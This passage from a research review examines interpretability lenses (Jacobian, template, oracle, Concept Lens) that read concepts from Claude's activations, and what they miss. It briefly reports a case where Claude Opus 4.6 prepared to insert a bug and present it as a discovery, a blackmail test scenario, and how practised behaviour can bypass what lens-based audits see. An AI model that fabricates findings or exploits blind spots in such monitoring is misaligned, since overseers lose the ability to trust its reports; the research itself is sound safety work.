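The lens also misses words that are about to appear. Gurnee and colleagues took transcripts in which the model's next word was on the template list, and found that word in the top ten of the final-layer readout only 67 percent of the time. This should be an easy test, since the model has practically settled on what to write by the last layer. Certain other words ranked near the top in a large share of unrelated transcripts. The researchers removed those words from the list, which stops the false alarms but means the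 lens will also miss them where they are relevant.

The template lens recovers much of what the Jacobian lens misses when a concept's name has several tokens. In the blackmail test, it shows "blackmail" where the Jacobian lens shows "black" and "ext", and swapping the two composers' templates does turn "Russian" into "German". For single-token concepts, the lenses perform about equally well. The template lens was slightly worse at reading and somewhat better at swaps on the 126-prompt test, and the reverse was true on another set of 50 prompts.

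A template lens can still miss concepts that are not on its list. Each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, so at 300 runs per word the full list would take about 3.8 million runs, and there are far more phrases than words. Gong and colleagues built a template lens with 38,400 concepts and tested it on 2,400 prompts whose intermediate concepts have multi-token names. The list contained only 25.7 percent of those concepts.

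### Phrases that nobody listed in advance

The oracle lens, also from Gurnee and colleagues, does not use the list. They first train a model, the reconstructor, to turn any phrase into a template vector. They then freeze the reconstructor and use reinforcement learning to train a second model, the oracle, to propose phrases for a given activation. They reward the oracle when a sum of the phrases' vectors, with non-negative weights, comes close to the activation. To read an activation, they sample several phrases from the oracle and fit a weight for each.

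On average, the phrases explain 31 percent of the whitened variance of Claude Haiku 4.5's activations in the assistant's turns. Whitening gives every direction the same weight, so this figure isn't comparable with shares of ordinary variance. Activations also contain much that doesn't belong in a workspace, so the figure doesn't mean that the lens misses 69 percent of the concepts in use.

The phrases can be more detailed than any list of single tokens. After a user mentions a dangerous dose of a painkiller, one phrase is "this dosage be toxic and that's dangerous!". On a piece of faulty code, the oracle lens produces "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug. In the blackmail test, the phrases include "expose his affair and".

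At most positions, however, the phrases read like predictions of the text to come. Comments on the situation appear mainly at periods, line breaks and the closing tags of messages. If predictions take up most of the ten phrases at a position, an intermediate concept can easily be left out. Because the phrases are sampled, one may also appear in one run and not the next. For two of the nine published examples, Gurnee and colleagues show whichever of five runs explained the most variance. The oracle lens also depends on template vectors and may share their tendency to follow correlations. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens is less likely to produce made-up content than natural language autoencoders, whose two halves are trained together.

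Gong and colleagues propose Concept Lens, a two-stage method that needs much less compute. First, they take tokens from a Jacobian lens readout, including some ranked well below the top, and have the model complete each one into a concept with the original prompt in context. For the black hole prompt, "black" might lead to "black hole". They then compute a vector for each candidate concept. To do this, they give the model an instruction to remember the concept, followed by the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and record the activations from that sentence. Finally, they subtract what all the vectors have in common and rank the candidates by how well their vectors match the activation they want to read.

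In the first stage, the models completed the concept correctly in 89.9 percent of cases when given the prompt and the correct first token. This alone would prove little, because a person could do the same without seeing any activation. The second-stage ranking, however, depends on the activation. When Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and replaced only the activation with one from a prompt that implied a different concept, the ranking shifted toward that concept.

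They tested the method on the 2,400 prompts in five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using both the Jacobian lens and R-lens, a variant meant to be more faithful in early layers. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Method | Concept among the candidates | Concept in the top ten | Top ten when researchers add the concept to the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with the Jacobian lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
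| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template lens, 38,400 concepts | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

With the Jacobian lens, Concept Lens failed on 63.4 percent of prompts. On 56.5 percent, the right concept was never a candidate, so about nine in ten of the failures happened before any scoring. Concept Lens can complete a fragment of a concept's name, but it builds its candidates from tokens in the underlying lens, so a concept whose first token ranks too low there has little chance of becoming a candidate.

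Its hit rates don't quite measure sensitivity in the sense used here, because a prompt may imply a black hole without the model representing one on the way to its answer. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts don't guarantee that the model does. Their swaps give some evidence that the models use these concepts. With the Jacobian lens version, replacing one concept's vector with another's brought the new answer into the top ten and pushed the old one out in 16 to 59 percent of trials, depending on the model. With templates, this happened in at most 10 percent of trials, which is hard to reconcile with the good results for template swaps on Claude. The two studies used different models and different template lists, and either difference could be responsible.

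Concept Lens also found concepts that no single token names. Llama 3.1 8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two puzzles, one of which contained a contradiction. The readout favored "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" for the other. These are chosen examples, but an auditor would want to know about the contradiction, and the model's answer doesn't reveal it.

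The three methods differ greatly in the resources they require. Gong and colleagues estimate that preparing a template lens takes 20 to 30 hours on an A100 GPU, plus $1,500 to $2,000 for writing the passages, and that preparing an oracle lens takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours for one layer. Adapting Concept Lens to Qwen 3.6 27B took 0.1 hours once a Jacobian lens was available.

### Why swaps of number words fail

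The lens can also miss a concept that has a single-token name. The 192 swaps were split evenly among countries, months, animals and number words, giving each category 48 trials (four questions with twelve pairs of concepts each). The swap put the expected answer first in 42 of the country trials and none of the number-word trials. Months and animals account for the other 34 of the 76 successes, most of them from months.

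Gurnee and colleagues found that they could predict these differences from workspace loading, their term for the cosine similarity between a concept's J-lens vector and the undisturbed activation. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest.

A failed swap is hard to interpret when loading is low, because the swap hardly changes the coordinates. If the coordinates on two countries are 5 and 1, swapping them changes each by 4. If the coordinates on two number words are 0.3 and 0.1, swapping them changes each by only 0.2. The model may then give its old answer even if it depends heavily on the number, because the swap barely changed whatever represents the number.

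Gurnee and colleagues give two possible explanations for why the lens misses small integers. The model may compute with them outside the workspace, as it seems to do with some routine tasks. Or it may hold them in the workspace along directions that do not line up with the vectors for the number tokens. In that case, the lens would miss number words because of its vocabulary, even though each has a token. Better vectors for the workspace would be enough to find the integers only if the second explanation is right.

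Doubling the strength of the swaps produced 25 more successes, but this doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. Only six country swaps had failed at the original strength, so at least 19 of the 25 came from the other three categories, but those could all have come from months and animals.

Other experiments in the same work suggest that number vectors are not always misaligned. When Claude had to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". For Claude Opus 4.5 on the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout in the order of the calculation. Activation patching, which doesn't rely on the lens, pointed to the same depths.

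In those cases Claude had worked the numbers out, whereas the swap test used numbers given in the prompt. The model might handle the two differently. A concept might also be spread over several tokens, such as "seven" and "7", so that swapping one leaves the other in place. For a question about the opposite of "small", Gurnee and colleagues swapped "big" and "bigger" together for "long" and "longer". Swapping a number's tokens together might also work better than swapping only one.

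Researchers could test this more decisively with a direction for "seven" that doesn't come from the lens. They could average activations over prompts that imply seven in different ways, subtract the average for other numbers, and swap along the resulting direction. If the swap changed the answers to all four questions and the number Claude reported thinking of, the number would be in the workspace and the token vector would be a poor representation of it. If only the answers changed, the first explanation would be more plausible.

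### Another vocabulary shows other concepts

If a model's vocabulary determines which concepts a lens can name, a lens applied to a model with a different vocabulary should reveal different concepts. The invited reviewer and two collaborators found what may be an example in Qwen 3.6 27B. Many tokens in Qwen's vocabulary are Chinese, and one Chinese token can stand for a phrase that takes several tokens in English.

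The researchers noticed four such tokens in the readouts. Two mean roughly "what does it mean" (是什么意思 and 是何含义), one means "what meaning" (什么意思) and one means "this sentence" (这句话). They first noticed the tokens at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,". A line break after the comma suggests a poem or a song, though the words alone could be ordinary prose. The Chinese tokens appeared there, and "song" or "poem" soon followed. When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the tokens were much less prominent and the genre appeared earlier.

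The same tokens appeared on crossword clues, tweets, wordplay and short unclear sentences, but much less often on Wikipedia articles. When the researchers subtracted these tokens' directions from the activations on ambiguous prompts, Qwen became worse at working out the context.

The reviewer calls these results preliminary. The tokens might only accompany confusion or be a by-product of resolving it, and subtracting any direction can damage a model in ways that look like a specific effect. The tokens were also fairly common in ordinary chat, which the team has yet to explain. Still, the finding is plausible. "What does it mean" is four words in English, so a Jacobian lens on a model with a mostly English vocabulary could show at most fragments of it, such as "what" or "mean", which few readers would investigate. The reviewer suspects that English-language models have similar concepts. Concept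 Lens or a template for the phrase could test that directly.

### A list of words leaves out how they relate

Even a lens with a name for every concept would return a list, and a list doesn't record how its entries belong together. Researchers call this the problem of binding. Suppose a model compares a spider with an ant, and the lens correctly shows "spider", "ant", "eight" and "six". If the activation were just the sum of the four vectors, it would be

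v_spider + v_eight + v_ant + v_six

whether the model had matched eight legs to the spider or to the ant. A model that keeps the two apart must represent the pairing somehow, perhaps with further directions or by using different token positions. Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that Claude imposes structure of this kind, and they say that a flat list of concepts cannot show it.

Phrases capture some of the relationships between words that single tokens miss. "Expose his affair" shows that the affair is what would be exposed, which "expose" and "affair" don't show separately. But the phrase doesn't show whether the model is planning to expose the affair, expecting someone else to do it, or predicting a sentence that mentions it.

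In safety audits, that difference can matter more than the words themselves. In Gurnee and colleagues' case studies, "fake" appears in the readout during the blackmail test, where they take it as a sign that Claude has recognized an artificial scenario. It also appears over the invented search results, which it seems to describe. In a third case, it appears on the verb "add" when Claude Opus 4.6, having failed to find a bug in some code, is about to insert one and present it as a discovery. The word describes a deception aimed at the model in the first two cases and a deception by the model in the third. The researchers could tell these apart because they had the transcripts. If a model planned a deception and wrote nothing that gave it away, a reader who found "fake" in the readout could not tell whose deception it was.

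## Information the model uses without it appearing in the readout

Claude can rely on a number without any number appearing in the readout, even when that number has its own token, so a larger vocabulary would not fix every miss. This seems to happen when a computation never passes through the workspace. A lens that reads the workspace cannot detect such a computation, however good its vectors are.

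### Counting characters with no number in the readout

Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed width. To continue such a text, Claude must break each line near the same column. Its input is a sequence of tokens without column positions, so Claude has to track how many characters are in the current line, compare that with the usual width and determine whether the next word will fit.

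Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eleven short passages of this kind and set three tasks on each. Claude had to continue the passage with suitable line breaks, state the line length, or give only the first letter of that number, so that forty-six calls for "F". The researchers counted the positions where a two-digit number or a number word reached the top three of the readout. Then they applied a swap at every position that exchanged each number in the forties for its counterpart in the sixties. One passage gave these results:

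| Task | Positions with a number in the readout | Claude's answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line at about the right column | Breaks it at the same place |
| State the line length | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the number's first letter | More than 20 | F | S |

The other passages followed the same pattern, and Claude did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial.

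An exact swap would have turned 46 into 66, so the answer of 65 is off by one. The count that reaches the workspace may be only approximate. When Claude silently counted the characters in a 40-character line, the lens showed "forty" together with 39, 41 and 43. Accuracy also depends on how the instruction is worded. For Claude Opus 4.5, between 14 and 56 percent of the top-ranked numbers matched the true width, depending on the phrasing.

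Claude never writes a number in the first-letter task, yet numbers appear at more positions than in either of the other tasks. This rules out the explanation that numbers appear only because Claude is about to write one. Unlike the other tasks, this one requires Claude to hold the count for a further step.

The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than they seem, because the number vectors may have been too weakly active for a swap to matter, as with the failed swaps of number words. The contrast between tasks is stronger evidence. The same lens finds the count in the same passages when a question requires it, so a missing token can't explain the empty readout, and a badly fitted vector is unlikely to. Claude could still hold the count in the workspace along some other direction while it wraps lines, and only a test with a direction from another source could rule that out.

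### Grammar without its labels

Grammar gives similar results. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude either to predict the next word or to name some property of the text. They placed each question before the same passage, so any difference in the readouts on the passage's tokens must come from the question.

Claude continued a passage that called for an adjective with "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" reached the readout's top ten at any position. When the question asked for the next word's part of speech, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions. Similarly, for a passage that called for a past-tense verb, "past" never appeared when Claude only had to continue the text, but it did appear when the question was when the events took place. Four more passages tested spelling dialect, register, grammatical number and tone. The name of the property appeared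 at few or no positions when the question asked for the next word, and at several when it asked Claude to name the property. Claude's predictions fit the property every time. For example, it continued the British-spelled passage with "colour".

The researchers did not intervene on the properties in these six published examples, so the evidence that Claude uses them comes from its output. That evidence is convincing for tense, where a wrong choice would be obvious, but it doesn't establish that Claude uses a single concept. Claude could arrive at "colour" by matching the spelling of "centre" and "labour" earlier in a text, without representing "British" at all, in which case the lens's omission of "British" would be correct.

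A further experiment looked for such representations directly, using four properties: programming language, tense, part of speech and capitalization. For each, the researchers built a probe by subtracting the average activation on texts without the property from the average on texts with it. They removed the probe's J-space component, using up to 25 J-lens vectors, so the probe measured only what lay outside the J-space. They compared three conditions, with 24 texts per property. Claude read a text with a neutral instruction, read the same text with an instruction to imagine it had the property, or read a text that actually had the property.

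Claude might read a JavaScript function and be told to imagine that the code was Python. Instructions like this typically raised the property's name in the readout by several standard deviations relative to the neutral condition, while the probe stayed within about one standard deviation of its starting value. Real examples moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. A real past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by about six, but "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

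The researchers built the probe from real past-tense text, so its response to such sentences is unsurprising. A probe also shows only that an activation encodes a property, not that the model uses it. The experiment does show that Claude can encode tense strongly, along a consistent direction, while the word for it is absent from the readout. Since Claude also chose the correct verbs, the lens probably missed information the model was using, though a swap along the tense probe's direction would be better evidence.

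The readout can also mislead in the opposite way, by showing a property that the model has only been told to imagine. When Claude is instructed to imagine that JavaScript code is Python, the readout shows "python" even though Claude still encodes the code as JavaScript, so someone who trusted the readout would get the language wrong.

### "Spanish" in the readout without an effect

A word can also appear in the readout and correctly describe the text without driving the answer. To show this, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eight prose passages, each in a language that the text never mentions. They asked it to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway through. They then swapped the language for another at the tokens of the question.

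For the Spanish passage, a swap from Spanish to French changed the language Claude named to French. It also changed Claude's answers to questions that depend on the language. The famous author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, the word for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the currency before the euro from the peseta to the franc. But Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the researchers inserted a French sentence into the passage, Claude detected the change of language with or without the swap.

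Across the eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often in all four tasks. The answers followed the swap on essentially every trial in the first two tasks and hardly ever in the other two. The readout alone therefore does not show which answers depend on the name.

However, the language swap covered only the question, so Claude could have read the language from its activations on the passage when continuing the text. The line-length swap covered every position, so extending the language swap to the passage would make the two experiments easier to compare.

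### Removing the J-space across fourteen tasks

Those experiments each changed one chosen concept. To test the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position and removed the activation's component along each of them throughout a band of layers. They exempted the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens in an undisturbed run, to disrupt Claude's intermediate content without disrupting the words it was about to write. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

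As a check, the researchers ran the ablation on two-step factual questions that Claude normally answers almost perfectly. The heavy version brought accuracy close to zero. On ordinary text, Claude's predictions changed far less at most positions. The predictions that did change tended to rely on something Claude had inferred from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without the J-space content, Claude still wrote fluently, but its continuations were more generic.

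The researchers then measured Claude Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. Five were essentially unaffected even by the heavy ablation:

- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions
- SQuAD, in which the answer is a span of a given text
- CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical
- classifying the sentiment of a text
- picking the odd one out of a group

Performance on seven tasks fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with no ablation. These tasks were two-step factual questions, TriviaQA (trivia questions without answer options), completing analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, summarization, translation and writing sonnets.

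The other two tasks used the same grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Claude's performance dropped much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues think writing the steps down reduces how much Claude has to hold in the J-space. To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, a model has to hold 21 and then 42 internally. If it writes both numbers down, later positions can read them from the text, and each step requires only one operation.

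In all five robust tasks, Claude chooses from given options, applies a label or copies from the text, while most of the tasks that failed require it to produce something that isn't on the page. Damage to an activation may rarely change a choice among four options, but a long answer gives that damage many chances to cause an error. If each token had a 2 percent chance of going wrong, a 100-token answer would contain at least one error 87 percent of the time. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because long, written-out solutions to math problems withstood the ablation better than short answers did.

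A task that the model can still do after the ablation may still depend on the workspace. The ablation removes only ten of the roughly 25 J-lens vectors that are typically active, so the model could be using the others, or workspace content that has no J-lens vector.

Results from other models suggest that such damage depends on which directions researchers remove. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a Qwen model kept 64 percent of its originally correct answers after ten J-lens directions were ablated, compared with 97 percent in the control condition. Removing only the direction for the concept the question was about left 72 percent correct.

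*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* also found that an ablation can hide a model's reliance on a concept. Ouro is a looped model, which passes its activations through the same layers several times. Removing a concept's direction in the second loop alone changed none of the correct answers, because later loops rebuilt what was missing. They could not rebuild the wider J-space content in the same way, so removing a single direction understates what that loop contributes. Later layers of an ordinary model might also restore a deleted concept. This is less likely in the ablation on Claude, which removes ten directions at each of many layers.

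### Whether "automatic" explains anything

Gurnee and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing flexible from automatic computation. In their account, the J-space matters when a model has to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the prompt specifies. The first-letter question is an example, because few texts require spelling out a line length. A well-practised operation can run on its own fixed path. When Claude wraps text, it always uses the count for the same purpose, so the count doesn't need to be available to other operations.

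This matches global workspace theory's account of people and fits the line-length experiment well. But the researchers chose tasks where the distinction seemed clear, and they say they cannot predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space.

They also suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as an operational definition of "automatic" for language models. That would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition, so no experiment could count against it. The word would still be a convenient label for the results, but it would not help an auditor predict which parts of a model's work a lens can show.

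Several results are hard to predict from the ordinary meaning of the word. The researchers describe both MMLU, which held up, and TriviaQA, which did not, as involving recall of facts. Noticing a change of language means answering an explicit question about the text, which sounds like a report, yet the swap did not affect it. Performance on translation fell sharply, though translation is surely among the tasks language models practise most.

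Even within one calculation, the J-space may matter more for one step than for a similar one. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swapping the lens coordinates of 4 or 17 had essentially no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer, which suggests that the first addition takes place outside the J-space. Swapping the 7 in the final addition made the corresponding answer considerably more likely, though it did not become the top answer. Both steps add small numbers, so the operation itself does not explain the difference.

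The role of the J-space also varies with depth. In another test, 63 prompts implied something without naming it, for example by describing a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. In one condition Claude had to name the country, and in the other it had to name a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for the implied concept in the earlier workspace layers barely changed Claude's ability to name it, but made Claude about five times as likely to give the implied answer when it had to avoid it. Removing the vector in the late layers made Claude less likely to give that answer in either condition. So Claude did not need this vector in the earlier layers even for explicit report, the standard example of a task that needs the workspace.

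An account predicts little if it can explain any result after the fact. Each of these cases can be explained that way. A trivia question may involve a hidden intermediate step, and a translator has to express a meaning in whichever language the prompt asks for.

A fairer test would classify the tasks before measuring them. People who don't know the results could rate how familiar each operation is likely to be to the model, and researchers could then check whether the ratings predict the damage from ablation. Researchers could also make a flexible task automatic by training a model on the first-letter question over thousands of passages. If the account is right, numbers should gradually disappear from the readout while the answers stay correct.

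### Evidence from other models

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tested part of this account by applying a related lens to models that process both images and text. The researchers showed the models national flags and asked questions that required identifying the country, then its capital, then a fact about the capital. In 40 such cases, replacing the component for the unstated country could redirect the final answer, and intervening on the capital as well gave more control. This is evidence from a different kind of model that flexible tasks use the workspace. Every flag question needs several steps, so these cases don't test whether automatic tasks bypass it.

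*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) argues that when ablating a channel makes a task fail, this shows that information flows through the channel, but not what happens to it there. The channel might only relay information, whereas global workspace theory says that the workspace recombines it. The paper proposes a protocol to tell whether a model ignores its workspace, relays information through it or recombines information there. The protocol was correct in all 4,096 cases on reference systems built to relay or recombine. Among models trained with a workspace, it found that one ignored the workspace, another relayed information through it and a third recombined information there.

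These models are small (one architecture in the study has 6.9 million parameters), and their designers built the workspace in. The results don't transfer directly to Claude, but they show that a model can have a workspace without using it as the theory describes.

In Claude, the swaps in the arithmetic problem show more than the ablation does. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced 21 with 63, the answer 133, or 63 × 2 + 7, became much more likely. When they replaced 42 with 63, the answer 70, or 63 + 7, became more likely. The same number led to different answers depending on where it entered the calculation, so later steps must operate on it. This is good evidence, but only for one prompt and one kind of task.

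### The lens, the workspace and the auditor

As with the number words, any readout may be empty because the model bypassed the workspace or because the lens is imperfect. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, the invited reviewer thinks both occur. For line length, the contrast between tasks favors a bypass. The evidence for tense and dialect also favors a bypass, but less strongly.

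A readout that shows no number while the model wraps lines may be correct if the lens is meant to show only the workspace, but it is incomplete if the lens is meant to list every concept the model is using. Researchers who report the lens's sensitivity therefore have to specify whether it covers every concept in use or only those in the workspace. Otherwise, the same readout could count as a success in one study and a miss in another.

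Information outside the workspace can still affect a model's behavior, which is usually what an auditor cares about. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model gives worse advice to people who write in a particular dialect. In the British-spelling example, Claude adapted its own spelling while the name of the dialect was almost absent from the readout. A model might adjust the quality of its advice in the same way, and searching the readouts for dialect names would then find nothing. The auditor could find the problem without a lens by sending the same request in two dialects and comparing the answers. The same concern applies to misaligned behavior that a model has practised until it no longer needs the workspace.

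Asking the model directly can make the information appear in the readout, but it changes the computation under study. A language model reads from left to right, so a question placed after a passage cannot alter the activations on the passage. The auditor has to put the question first and run the model again. If "past" then appears, the auditor has learned that Claude can identify the tense when asked, but still doesn't know how it chose its verbs in the original run. The question itself may also cause the word to appear, as when an auditor asks whether a writer is British and sees "British" in the readout. When Gurnee and colleagues merely mentioned a category item or a math expression in the prompt, the target appeared at the top of the readout on most trials while Claude copied an unrelated sentence.

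## The part of the activation the lens leaves out

Without changing the prompt, an auditor can still check how much of an activation the lens accounts for. Gurnee and colleagues split each activation into the part they could rebuild from a few J-lens vectors and the part left over. The leftover part is much larger, but its size alone doesn't show whether the model uses it.

### Cones instead of a subspace

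Because a layer has more J-lens vectors than dimensions, anyone free to use all of them, with positive and negative weights, could write almost any activation exactly. Nothing would be left over. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only short sums with non-negative weights. The J-space of a layer is the set of all vectors

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0

where v₁ to vₖ are any k of that layer's J-lens vectors. The limit k varies between experiments, but is typically 25 or less.

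With k = 1, the J-space is a set of rays from the origin, one per token. With k = 2, it also contains the flat wedge between each pair of rays. Every choice of k vectors gives a cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones. A model with GPT-2's vocabulary and k = 25 would have about 10⁹² cones.

Despite its name, the J-space is not a subspace. Adding two points in a subspace always gives another point in it. But adding a point built from 25 J-lens vectors to one built from 25 others usually gives a point that needs all 50, which is too many for the J-space. The J-space content also isn't held in a separate block of numbers in the activation. Dehaene and Naccache note that J-space directions use the same units that carry everything else, whereas their theory of the brain predicts dedicated workspace neurons.

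Because the J-space does not allow negative weights, it cannot include a backwards push along v_spider. If a model marked the absence of a spider with such a push, the push would generally end up in the remainder. Gurnee and colleagues' formal definition describes cones in words, but its formula projects onto the full span of the k vectors, which would permit negative weights. Their experiments use non-negative sums, as does the definition in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026).

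### Splitting a vector

The J-space component of a vector is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and the remainder is the vector minus that component. There are too many cones (10⁹²) to check each one for the nearest point, so Gurnee and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called gradient pursuit.

Gradient pursuit builds the sum one vector at a time. It takes the dot product of every J-lens vector with the remainder, which is the activation minus the current sum, and adds the vector with the largest result. Then it adjusts the weights of all the vectors chosen so far, in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and repeats with the new remainder until it has chosen k vectors. In the non-negative version, no weight may fall below zero.

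For example, the spider swap used the made-up vectors v_spider = (1, 0, 0) and v_ant = (0.6, 0.8, 0), with an activation of (5.6, 0.8, 2). The activation's dot products with them are 5.6 and 4.0, so the pursuit picks "spider" first, with a weight of 5.6. That leaves (0, 0.8, 2), which has a dot product of 0.64 with v_ant, so the pursuit picks "ant" next. Further adjustments bring the weights towards 5 and 1. At those weights, the component is (5.6, 0.8, 0) and the remainder is (0, 0, 2).

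A part's share of the variance is its squared length divided by the squared length of the whole vector. In this example, the component's share is 32/36, or 89 percent. The share is much smaller in real concept vectors. For it to fall to 6.5 percent in this example, the third number would have to be about 21 instead of 2.

Gradient pursuit takes the best next step without looking ahead, so it can choose a word that is close to the right one. On the arithmetic prompt (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its selections included "twent", 26 and 29 as well as 21. Gurnee and colleagues explain that it may select a close but wrong word while a concept is still forming, then select the concept itself a few layers later. The remainder therefore depends partly on the algorithm, and a different search could move some content into or out of it.

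### How much the J-space holds

To estimate how many J-lens vectors are active at once, Gurnee and colleagues kept adding vectors to the sum until the next one improved the fit less than a random direction would. The number is close to zero in the first third of the layers, then rises to a plateau in the workspace layers, where the median is about 25 and the number varies with the text.

Dehaene and Naccache suspect that 25 vectors represent fewer than 25 ideas, because several tokens can describe one object or scene. An experiment with word lists supports them. Claude read lists of 80 words, and at each comma the researchers counted the list words among the top 25 tokens at any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, nearly the whole list appeared after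 Claude had read only the first few words, because the readout was showing the category through its members.

In the unrelated lists, older words dropped out of the readout. But Claude can still use attention to retrieve them from the positions where they appeared, so a word missing from the readout at one comma isn't necessarily lost.

The J-space component also accounts for little of the activation. With the typical number of active vectors, it explains at most 10 percentage points more of the variance than a random control set does. A commenter on Anthropic's summary guessed that the rebuilt activations would differ considerably from the originals, and these figures support that guess. If a reconstruction explains 10 percent of a vector's variance, its error is about 95 percent of the vector's length (√0.9 ≈ 0.95).

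The control matters because some direction in a large dictionary will partly match any vector by chance. If an arbitrary vector with GPT-2's 1,600 dimensions were compared with 50,257 random directions, the best match would have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 and account for roughly 1 percent of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues report a median J-space share of 6 to 7 percent for the vectors of individual concepts without subtracting a control, so some of that share may also be due to chance.

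Another estimate uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), trained networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues scored each feature against the J-lens vectors and counted it as aligned with the J-space if a few tokens' scores stood out sharply from the rest. They measured this with excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and high for a distribution with extreme outliers. They excluded features that merely promote the next token, since these also pass the test. Aligned features then made up at most about 15 percent of the dictionary.

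One aligned feature responds to phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", and its top tokens are words for "limit" in several languages. Typical features outside the J-space respond to the variable in a countdown loop or the first digit of a page range in a citation. But the kurtosis test would also reject an abstract concept spread thinly over many words, so the other 85 percent may include such concepts as well as bookkeeping.

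### Swapping the two parts separately

If the remainder held only bookkeeping, changing it should not affect what Claude reports or concludes. Gurnee and colleagues tested this twice, each time starting from a concept vector obtained without the lens.

To test verbal report, the researchers recorded Claude's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space component and a remainder, using k = 16. Then they returned to the task in which Claude silently picks an item from a category and names it, and swapped the item for another along the J-lens vectors, the J-space components or the remainders. A swap succeeded if the new item was among Claude's five most likely outputs.

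The reasoning test used 90 two-step factual questions with an unstated intermediate answer, such as China. Each intermediate's vector was the average activation over prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different things about it, minus the average over all intermediates. With k = 25, the J-space component typically held 10 to 15 percent of the variance. In this test, a swap succeeded only if the answer that matched the new intermediate came first.

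| What the researchers swapped | Verbal report | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

Swapping the remainder from China to France leaves the J-space component still representing China, and swapping only the component leaves the remainder representing China. The tests therefore measure which part determines the model's answer when the two conflict. On the two-step questions, the J-space component did so much more often, despite its small share of the variance.

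The remainder still changed the answer to about 25 of the 90 questions, or about 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval: about 20 to 38 percent), so the effect is unlikely to be noise.

### Equal sizes and natural sizes

In the verbal-report test, Gurnee and colleagues rescaled every edit to the same size, which favors the smaller part. A component with 6.5 percent of a vector's variance has √0.065, or about a quarter, of its length, while the remainder has √0.935, or about 97 percent. Making them equal strengthens the component by a factor of about 3.8 relative to the remainder. The figures of 59 and 5 percent therefore compare the effects of the two parts at equal length, not at the lengths they have in the model.

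Dividing the percentages by 3.8 wouldn't correct them, because a swap either reaches the top five or doesn't. The correction also depends on the common size, which the researchers don't specify. If they enlarged the component to the length of the whole vector, the remainder stayed close to its natural size, so its 5 percent is a fair result and only the component's 59 percent is inflated. If they shrank the remainder to the length of the component, its 5 percent came from an edit at about a quarter of natural strength.

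A related experiment makes the second possibility less worrying. The researchers told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, added a concept at various strengths while it read the user's message, and asked what it noticed. At its best strength, the J-space component led Claude to report the concept almost as often as the J-lens vectors did. The remainder produced few reports even at strengths several times larger, a difference that roughly matches the two components' natural proportions. So the remainder probably does have little effect on verbal reports.

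Gurnee and colleagues mention no rescaling for the two-step questions. Without it, the size of a swap depends on how much of each part the activation already contains, so the edit to the remainder would be larger than the edit to the J-space component. With 10 to 15 percent of the variance in the component, the remainder is 2.4 to 3 times as long. If the edits kept roughly those proportions, the larger edit succeeded less than half as often as the smaller one, at 28 percent compared with 61 percent. This test would then be better evidence for the J-space than the verbal-report test, even though the gap in success rates looks less dramatic.

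### What the clamp rules out

The remainder might change answers by leading later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the remainder swaps while clamping the relevant J-lens coordinates to their values from an undisturbed run. For the two-step questions, they clamped the coordinates of the token that names the intermediate and of the tokens in the intermediate's J-space component. The swaps' success rate fell from 28 to 6 percent, a drop of nearly four fifths.

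Besides blocking a route, the clamp resets those coordinates at every layer to their values from the undisturbed run, where they stand for China. The remainder, which now stands for France, has to compete with a "China" signal that later layers might otherwise have weakened. This competition could cause some of the drop. A cleaner test would clamp the coordinates to their average over many countries, which would keep France out of the J-space without supporting China.

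The implanted-thought experiment avoids this problem. Its undisturbed run contains no implanted concept, so the clamp holds the coordinates at values that favor nothing in particular. The remainder's few successes almost vanished in this experiment too. The evidence that the remainder acts through the J-space is therefore good for verbal report but only suggestive for two-step reasoning.

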